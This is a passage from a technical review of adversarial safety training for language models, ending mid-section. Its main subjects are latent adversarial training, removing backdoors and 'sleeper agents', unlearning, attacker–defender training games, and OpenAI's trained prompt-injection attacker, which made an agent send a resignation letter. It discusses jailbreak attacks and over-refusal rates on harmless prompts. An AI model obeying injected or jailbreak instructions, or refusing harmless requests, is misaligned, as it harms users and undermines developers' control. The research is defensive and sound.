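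The remedies so far limit the influence of the safety terms. The cut-offs in CAT do this directly, and CAPO does it with a finite target, which worked better on Phi-3-mini. But CAPO doesn't train on harmless data, and the Zephyr result with WARDEN shows how badly it can fail when the hard examples gain weight. Training on harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks, as in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, addresses the cause more directly. Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT stores its changes in a small set of added weights called an adapter, and Dékány and colleagues found that scaling the adapter up or down shifts this balance.

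## Training against perturbed hidden activations

CAT perturbs the input embeddings, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations in later layers. LAT has made models harder to jailbreak, weakened implanted backdoors and reduced what models reveal about topics that developers want them to forget. Its developers hope that it removes unwanted behaviour instead of suppressing it, but a few steps of further training can still restore much of the forgotten knowledge.

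### Why an internal layer

Researchers first perturbed hidden layers to make image classifiers more robust to ordinary small-perturbation attacks. In 2019, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* reported that classifiers that were robust to input perturbations were still highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden layers. Casper and colleagues instead targeted unforeseen failures, which they hypothesized are easier to trigger from inside the network than from the input.

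Suppose that a planted trigger of ten tokens sets a hidden unit $h$ to 1, that $h$ is 0 for every other prompt, and that the model misbehaves more as $h$ rises. A search over prompts has to find the trigger among $|\mathcal V|^{10}$ sequences, and a partly correct guess gives no sign of being close. An attacker who can change $h$ directly only has to follow the gradient. Training against that attacker could make the later layers insensitive to $h$, even if nobody finds the trigger.

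The perturbation $\delta$ enters between the first part of the network, $f_{\theta_1}$, and the second part, $g_{\theta_2}$. The outer step updates both parts, but the inner search only has to run $g_{\theta_2}$, because $f_{\theta_1}(x)$ stays the same as $\delta$ changes.

The radius is hard to choose because hidden units differ in how much they normally vary. Casper and colleagues tried scaling each unit's perturbation by that unit's standard deviation, which made no clear difference. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the attack in a region that the network uses.

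In principle, a network can make a fixed perturbation radius ineffective by enlarging its activations. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent the same problem. If the trigger in the example set $h$ to 10 and misbehaviour began only at 5, an attacker with a radius of 1 would not find the misbehaviour, so training would not remove the trojan.

### Experiments with images and text

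In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first implanted trojans by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations of the hidden layer the same size as LAT's. For text, ordinary adversarial training meant perturbing the embeddings. They varied the perturbation radius and tested many checkpoints so that they could plot robustness against clean performance and compare each method's best trade-offs.

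The image classifier was a ResNet-50, and they perturbed its activations just after the last convolutional layers. They tested it on photographs altered by 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT produced all of the best trade-offs. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch pasted onto the picture. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, its advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most checkpoints less robust to the unseen attacks.

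The gains were much smaller for a text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. LAT improved the area under the curve by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations on human-written adversarial texts, and by 1.0% more on trojans. LAT did best when clean and robust performance were about equally important, but the other methods gave some of the best trade-offs when one mattered more than the other.

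These comparisons favour LAT somewhat, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave high clean and robust performance. Layer 3 of 24 worked best for the text classifier. Ordinary adversarial training has no layer to choose, so this selection alone could explain a lead of about 1%.

For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight trojans planted among the desirable ones. They then trained it on desirable examples only, perturbing layer 4 of 32, and measured how much the loss on undesirable text rose. On BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmful or harmless, LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding perturbations. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, no method raised the loss on undesirable text without also raising it on desirable text, probably because the two were very similar.

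LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, although the trojans were identical. Under some settings, all three methods made the model more likely to produce a trojan's planted response. Training on clean data therefore doesn't reliably weaken a trojan, even when an adversary perturbs the hidden activations.

### Steering the attacker toward a known behaviour

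The attacker in these experiments is untargeted: it raises the loss on the desired output by any means, and turning the answer into gibberish counts as a success. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful answer to produce. Write $p_\delta(\cdot)$ for the probability that the perturbed model gives to an answer, $y$ for the safe answer and $\hat y$ for the harmful one. The attacker minimises

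$$L_{\text{att}}=-\log p_\delta(\hat y)-\log\big(1-p_\delta(y)\big),$$

and the defender minimises

$$L_{\text{def}}=\underbrace{-\log p_\delta(y)}_{\text{toward the safe answer}}\ \underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\delta(\hat y)\big)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\ +\ L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The retain loss is computed on ordinary conversations, with no perturbation applied. It is either the cross-entropy on good answers or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL version.

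Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this away term for CAT and rejected it. Its slope with respect to $\log p_\delta(\hat y)$ is $p_\delta(\hat y)/(1-p_\delta(\hat y))$, which falls from 1 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so the term needs no cut-off. The attacker's loss is the defender's with the two answers swapped, but the two losses are not exact opposites. As a result, holding the perturbation fixed in the outer step can miss part of the gradient even if the search for the perturbation is perfect.

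The perturbations act only at prompt tokens and change the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four roughly evenly spaced layers, each with its own Euclidean radius. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. They took projected gradient steps and set every radius with a sweep, but the 2024 version of the paper omits the radii and the number of steps.

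### Jailbreaks and backdoors

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to refusal training that already used CAT-style embedding perturbations. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, uses gradients to search for tokens. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance.

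| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding perturbations and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hidden layers. On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone, which reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but these rates were already so low that little improvement was possible. The combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used more than 700 times fewer passes through the network.

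Untargeted LAT, in which the attacker only had to prevent a refusal, did much worse than targeted LAT against prefilling and GCG. Against the other attacks it was comparable or slightly worse, and it harmed general performance less. Sheshadri and colleagues could still manually jailbreak the Llama 3 model trained with targeted LAT.

The backdoor experiments used five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. The defender knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like but not the keyword. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the LAT version, the attacker minimised the DPO loss with the preferences reversed. Both versions trained for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, and a reward model gave higher scores to safer answers.

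DPO alone did little against the backdoors and made one of them stronger, but adding LAT helped greatly. In one model, the average reward with the keyword present was −7.0 before training, −1.3 after DPO and 2.8 after DPO with LAT, compared with 3.9 for the LAT model without the keyword. In another model, LAT raised the reward with the keyword from −4.6 to 0.0, but the reward without it was 3.9, so the keyword evidently still changed that model's answers. LAT usually lowered the MMLU score by less than a percentage point relative to DPO, though the drop was 2.3 points in one run that trained on approximate reconstructions of the keyword.

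Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden trigger appears. Their experiments support this only when the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for. In earlier work by Casper and colleagues, LAT with an untargeted attacker sometimes made trojans worse.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose knowledge of a chosen subject. The attacker in this version looks for a perturbation that makes the model predict the unwanted text well, and the defender trains the model to predict it badly despite the perturbation.

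One experiment tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. A judge model scored how much Llama's answers revealed about the books. The baseline trained Llama toward a version of the text with generic names and details, and away from the original.

| Test | Original model | Baseline | Baseline with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 68.3% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 46.3% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
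| Plot summary in the prompt | 57.5% | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU score | 46.7% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

LAT roughly halved how much a jailbreak prompt could extract from the model and cut how much a plot summary could extract by two thirds. It also lowered the MMLU score by a further 1.7 points.

In a second experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two existing methods for removing potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr 7B. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted texts. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes their activations at one layer toward a fixed random vector. Gradient ascent alone lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For RMU, the attack worked best at the layer just before the one trained toward the random vector. An attack one layer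 earlier still needed a smaller radius, because otherwise it prevented the model from unlearning at all.

### Limiting the loss instead of the radius

A fixed radius limits the size of a perturbation regardless of its meaning. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, wanted perturbations that represent harmless rewordings of a question, so they limited their effect on the loss instead. They had found that the rewording that most damaged a model's answer tended to lie farther from the original question in a hidden layer, though the rank correlation between distance and drop in quality was a modest 0.36.

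Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), looks for the largest perturbation that leaves the loss almost unchanged:

$$\max_\delta\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon,$$

where $J_0$ is the loss on a good answer to the original question and $J_\delta$ is the loss with the perturbation. Here $\epsilon$ limits the change in the loss. Projection can't easily enforce such a limit, so Fu and Barez turned it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda\ge0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

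$$\min_\delta\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ -\|\delta\|+\lambda\big(|J_\delta-J_0|-\epsilon\big).$$

The search alternates between a gradient step on $\delta$ and an update of $\lambda$, which grows when the perturbation raises the loss by more than the allowed amount and shrinks when the increase is smaller. The outer step then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to lower $J_\delta$.

This first-order approximation, in which the outer step ignores the attacker's response, is one of two reasons the method can differ from ordinary fine-tuning. The other is that the search stops early. If the search solved its problem exactly, the perturbation would normally grow until it reached the limit, so $J_\delta$ would always equal $J_0$ plus or minus $\epsilon$. The full gradient of $J_\delta$, including the interaction term, would then equal the gradient of $J_0$, and the method would reduce to ordinary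 fine-tuning. Over eight inner steps, the perturbation grew at about the same rate whether $\epsilon$ was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, so its size apparently depended more on the number of steps than on the limit.

Fu and Barez tested models on 100 questions with ten rewordings each. For the worst wording of each question, they measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4. On Llama 3 8B, this rate was 1.44% after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.04% with LAT and 1.99% with LAP. On Mistral 7B, it was 0.01%, 1.38% and 1.59%. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B, LAP scored 4.98% on the same benchmark, so one method's results varied by more than the methods differed from each other. LAP avoided one side effect of LAT, which lowered Llama 3's score on an easy science test from 80.3% to 62.8%. With LAP, the score was 81.0%.

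### Keeping private details out of answers

LAT has also spread beyond safety training in the narrow sense. Fu and Barez count Vaccine, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, among its relatives, and a system from September 2026 uses LAT to protect personal data. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), several parties ask a language model questions about a confidential document $x$, and the answers must not repeat certain private details $s$ from it. For a question $q$, the training objective is

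$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}-\log\big(1-P_\theta(s\mid x,q;\,h+\delta)\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\theta_0})\big],$$

where $h$ is the perturbed hidden state and $P_{\theta_0}$ is the original model. The attacker raises the same term that the defender lowers, so this is a true min-max objective and, unlike in the jailbreak version of Sheshadri and colleagues, Danskin's theorem can justify holding the perturbation fixed.

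Duddu and He apply this to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Ministral 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They train only small adapters and tune the settings by grid search. For questions about single documents, they use 100 documents for training, 50 for tuning and 100 for testing, and they attack the models with AutoDAN and many-shot prompts. Because a model trained with LAT may still reveal a private detail by paraphrasing it, they add a second model that checks every answer and a third step that rewrites answers with leaks. They report that this complete system has negligible leakage and loses less than 6 percentage points on general tests. LAT could at most suppress the private details here, because the model still has to use the document to answer questions.

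### Removal or suppression

The argument that LAT removes knowledge rests on its effects extending beyond its training data. In the second unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their Harry Potter results also carried over to Spanish, and they weakened backdoors without knowing the keywords that triggered them. A model that had only learned to avoid certain phrasings would probably not have changed so broadly. But the same results are possible if the knowledge is still in the weights and the model has become less likely to use it.

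Further training is a better test because it should restore suppressed knowledge much faster than it could teach the subject from scratch. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each unlearned model for up to 20 steps on a single batch of two texts from the forbidden subject and recorded its highest score. The table shows two of their comparisons. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on computer security.

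| Method and subject | After unlearning | After re-learning | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
| RMU, computer security | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| RMU with LAT, computer security | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 |

Across all of Sheshadri and colleagues' comparisons, re-learning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models trained without LAT and 59.9% for models trained with it. They conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to re-learning. The models trained with LAT did end with lower scores, which is useful in practice. But in the two comparisons above, their scores rose at least as much as those of the models trained without LAT. Re-learning closed a smaller share of the gap for the LAT models because they started from lower scores.

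Two texts can't contain the answers to a broad biology exam, so most of the 28.5-point rise must have come from knowledge the model had kept, even though its score after unlearning was close to guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues are also cautious, writing that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal of the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. If the knowledge is gone, both models should relearn it at the same speed and need equally long adversarial prompts to reproduce the missing text. The paper's method confines knowledge of a subject to a component called a sink, which developers can later switch off. With the Harry Potter sink off, the model came close to the one that never saw the data on both tests. The two-text experiment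 had no such model for comparison, so it can show that knowledge survived LAT but can't measure how much was lost.

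## When the attacker is another language model

CAT and LAT perturb a model's embeddings and activations, which no chat user can do. A second language model can instead attack with ordinary text, rewriting harmful requests until the first model answers them, and developers can train it to do this better. Training against such attackers has made models much more resistant to rewritten prompts, which CAT did not reliably protect against. However, gradients can't pass through the text exchanged between the two models, so each model can learn only from the other's current behaviour.

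### The game between two policies

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. The attacker is a policy $\rho_\phi$ that turns a seed request $s$ into a prompt $x$, and the defender is the model under training, a policy $\pi_\theta$ that answers $x$ with $y$. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, write the game as two coupled problems:

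$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb E\Big[R_{\text{att}}(s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\rho_\phi(x\mid s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)}\Big],\qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The attacker and defender each maximise their reward minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. The penalty also keeps the attacks readable. If $R_{\text{att}}=-R_{\text{def}}$, the game is zero-sum apart from the penalties. The attacker's weights retain what worked on earlier requests, whereas CAT's search starts again for every request.

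The gradient cannot pass through the sampled text $x$ because sampling is a discrete choice. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.70 and the model picks it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that value. If the number is 0.50, the model picks the token, and it still does after a small update raises the probability to 0.71. Almost every small change in the weights leaves the text unchanged, and a few replace one token with another, so the derivative of the text is zero or undefined.

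Reinforcement learning gets around this by differentiating the probability of the text instead:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_\phi}[R(x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_\phi}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\phi\log\rho_\phi(x\mid s)\big].$$

Here $R(x)$ is the attacker's average reward over the defender's answers to $x$. The update makes high-reward prompts more likely, and the defender affects it only through $R(x)$. The defender treats the attacker's prompts as fixed data, which is the first-order approximation again. To include the interaction term, the defender would have to differentiate through the attacker's training.

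### One round of Adversarial Preference Learning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, update both sides with DPO, the baseline in the LAT backdoor experiments. For a prompt $x$, a better answer $y$ and a worse answer $\hat y$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y,\hat y)=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y\mid x)}\Big),$$

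where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more strongly than the reference model does.

Attacker and defender start as copies of the same chat model. A round of Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) begins with 1,024 requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, each of which comes with a better and a worse answer. The attacker writes eight variants of every request, and each variant $x'$ earns the reward

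$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x')}.$$

The first term is high when the variant makes the defender favour the worse answer. The second term lowers the score of variants that also mislead the reference model. With $\alpha=0.2$, a variant with log-ratios of 3 for the defender and 5 for the reference scores 2. A variant with log-ratios of 2.5 and 0 scores higher, at 2.5, although it misleads the defender less.

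The variants with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair for the attacker, and DPO trains it to write more prompts like the highest-reward variant. DPO also trains the defender to prefer $y$ to $\hat y$, with the highest-reward variant replacing the original request. Each model takes eight optimisation steps, and the next round starts from the updated models.

The reward uses only the probabilities of two answers already in the dataset, so it needs no outside judge. But the attacker therefore learns to make a particular bad answer more likely, which may not be the harmful answer the defender would write on its own. The reward also has no term that preserves the meaning of the request.

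At $\alpha=1$, the attacker's reward would be the negative of the margin that the defender's DPO loss increases, so the two sides would have opposite goals. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.2$, which makes the game non-zero-sum, and they don't claim that it reaches an equilibrium. A judge rated the trained model's answers safer than the original model's 83.3% of the time at 0.2, compared with 65.0% at 1. But the test used only 60 prompts, and both 0.1 and 0.4 gave 71.7%, so the peak at 0.2 may be partly due to chance.

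The table shows attack success rates for Mistral 7B. The third column gives the rates when another language model rewrote the requests. The last column gives refusals on XSTest.

| Training | Plain requests | Rewritten requests | GCG | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.25% | 46.25% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO without an attacker | 32.50% | 33.00% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
| CAPO | 33.75% | 27.50% | 53.75% | 28.67% |
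| APL with an untrained attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 55.00% | 31.56% |
| APL | 11.25% | 16.00% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

An untrained attacker did little better than no attacker, so most of APL's gain came from training the attacker. The gain was much smaller on Llama 3 8B, which was already fairly safe. GCG's success rate on that model fell from 16.25% to 13.75%.

Wang and colleagues describe the XSTest figures as false refusals on 250 harmless prompts and acknowledge the increase as a drawback. However, all of these percentages correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 450, and most do not correspond to a whole number out of 250. The full XSTest has 450 prompts, 200 of them harmful, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

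### Self-play as a zero-sum game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a seed request as an attack, then answers that attack. In each role, it reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier labels the prompt and the answer, and the defender earns a reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the exact opposite. Half of the seeds are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

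Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing its own policy alone. They assume that an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. If the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward would have to be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

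The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed. If the defender samples its answers, the same argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. That bound allows unsafe answers up to half the time on a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, if the safe answers earn the maximum reward of 1.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. In training, they add rewards for correct formatting and for attacks that preserve the harmfulness of the seed. They treat these rewards as limits on the allowed policies and argue that the theorem still applies. But under one of these limits, the defender can't refuse harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything policy in the proof. The limits may also rule out an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt.

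The experiments provide better evidence for self-play. Harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5 14B, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of prompts and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, self-play did no better than training on the fixed prompts. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time after self-play, down from 76%.

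### Separate models with different rewards

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains the two as separate models in the same loop. For Llama 3.1, they had to use an attacker with its safeguards removed, since the standard version refused to write attacks.

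AdvGame avoids a zero-sum game, in which the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. Instead, the attacker wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed if the defender deflects the request. The attacker writes two prompts per seed, and the defender answers each one twice. A judge model picks the better answer to each prompt for the defender's DPO update, then compares the two winning answers to choose the better attack. A prompt that has lost the meaning of its seed cannot win.

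Paulus and colleagues claim a unique Nash equilibrium for policies that can set the probability of every text independently. The drift penalties make each side's problem strongly concave, and the solutions are

$$\pi^*(y\mid s,x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y)/\beta},\qquad \rho^*(x\mid s)\propto\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,e^{\bar R_{\text{att}}(s,x)/\beta},$$

where $\bar R_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's average reward against $\pi^*$. This equilibrium does not promise safety, because every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, bad answers become very rare. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

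The defender's solution is independent of the attacker only because the defender knows the seed, whereas a real defender sees only the prompt. If the attacker can produce the same prompt from a harmful seed and a harmless one, the defender's best response depends on how often the attacker produces it from each. Real networks also can't set every probability independently, so uniqueness and convergence aren't guaranteed for them.

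Paulus and colleagues tested both methods, using a published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen and training their own for Llama. The last column shows how often the models answered harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | HarmBench jailbreaks | PAIR | GCG | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
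| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 25.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 7.4% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

AdvGame protects better against PAIR than against GCG, while CAT shows the opposite pattern on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. This fits AdvGame's training, in which the attacker writes readable text and never searches for suffixes. The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, since Liu and colleagues report that their own version of Self-RedTeam answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts.

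The results don't establish that a non-zero-sum game is better. AdvGame also used much larger judge models. A variant with separate models and different rewards, but with numerical scores and ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 14.9% on the HarmBench jailbreaks with Qwen, only slightly below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the full method one at a time:

| Version of AdvGame on Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
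|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of past weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than the comparative judge or the averaging did.

AdvGame and LAT gave Llama models similar protection against the HarmBench jailbreaks, which succeeded 7.4% of the time against AdvGame and 7.0% against LAT. The AdvGame model answered 88% of the harmless XSTest questions and the LAT model 62%, but DAN prompts succeeded against the AdvGame model 42% of the time and never against the LAT model. Over-refusal after LAT varies widely between versions. The version Liu and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions.

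### Cycling and loss of variety

When each side responds only to the other's latest move, training can cycle. The defender might learn to refuse role-play prompts, lose some of that resistance while learning to handle a new disguise, and then face role-play again. The same problem appears with the loss $wd$, where the defender changes the number $w$ to lower the loss and the attacker changes the number $d$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $w = d = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step. If they take turns, they circle it indefinitely.

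Drift penalties can stop the cycling. If $0.05w^2$ is added to the defender's loss and $0.05d^2$ to the attacker's, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step even with simultaneous updates. Averaging also helps, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. AdvGame uses both, and samples prompts and answers from copies of the two models whose weights are running averages. Its poor results without averaging are consistent with cycling, but Paulus and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to recent changes. Testing later defenders on earlier attacks would help to distinguish these explanations.

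Paulus and colleagues also train the attacker against the better of the defender's two answers, so that it learns to attack a slightly improved defender. An earlier method, LifelongSA, froze one side while training the other and retrained the defender from scratch in each of two rounds. HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded against LifelongSA's defender 1.3% of the time, but the defender answered only 11.2% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

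An attacker's prompts can also lose variety. Without a drift penalty, its best response to a fixed defender is to put all its probability on the most successful prompt. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and sorted its prompts into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of them, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also changed the intent of many seeds. Self-play kept the attacks more varied because the defender learned to resist each successful tactic, so the attacker gained less by repeating it. But a defender that kept learning was not enough by itself, since variety was lowest when the model played both roles without private reasoning.

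### A trained attacker at OpenAI

Attackers also target agents, models that act on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find such attacks on its browser agent.

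Before it commits to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed, and uses the same records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

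OpenAI says it found attack strategies that its human testers had missed, including some that steered the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an email made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had released an adversarially trained version of the agent to all Atlas users by December 2025. It published no attack success rates from before or after the training, and Tech Digest reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

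## Differentiating through the inner steps

A defender who trains against another language model has to treat that model's prompts as fixed data. When the attack consists of gradient steps, the defender can calculate how the attack's result would change if the defended model's weights were slightly different. The exact outer gradient includes this change, and for harmful fine-tuning it can point in a very different direction from the first-order gradient, which leaves the change out. The exact gradient takes a lot of computation for a large model, so researchers have developed approximations that need less because they leave out different parts of it.

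### A product of Jacobians

Suppose that an attacker downloads a model with weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes it for $K$ steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_0=\theta,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k).$$

The defender wants to choose $\theta$ so that $L_{\text{def}}(\theta_K)$ is low. A small change in $\theta_k$ affects $\theta_{k+1}$ in two ways. It carries over directly, and it changes the gradient that the attacker follows. The size of the second effect depends on the Hessian $H_k$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{att}}$ at $\theta_k$. The Jacobian of one step is therefore $I-\alpha H_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps:

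$$\nabla_\theta\, L_{\text{def}}(\theta_K)=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\,g_K.$$

Here $g_K$ is the gradient of the defender's loss with respect to the attacked weights, evaluated at the end point. The first-order approximation treats every Jacobian as the identity, so it uses $g_K$ alone.

The defender starts with the vector $v=g_K$ and works backwards through the attack, replacing $v$ with $v-\alpha H_kv$ at each step. This requires only the Hessian-vector product $H_kv$, not the full Hessian, which would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Standard software can compute $H_kv$ as the gradient of the scalar $v^\top\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k)$, with $v$ held fixed. The backward pass needs a record of every inner step, so its memory use grows with the length of the attack.

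The formula is slightly different when the attacker perturbs embeddings or activations. The weights then shape the loss that the attacker climbs, but they aren't its starting point. Without a projection, the perturbation's dependence on the weights builds up as

$$\frac{\partial\delta_{k+1}}{\partial\theta}=(I+\alpha H_k)\frac{\partial\delta_k}{\partial\theta}+\alpha M_k,$$

where $H_k$ now contains second derivatives with respect to the perturbation and $M_k$ contains the mixed derivatives with respect to perturbation and weights. In the earlier one-weight example, the attacker climbed $wd-d^2$ in steps of 0.25, so $H_k=-2$ and $M_k=1$. The derivative of $d$ is 0.25 after one step and 0.375 after two, and it approaches 0.5, the derivative of the exact solution $d^*=w/2$.

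### A start that stops mattering

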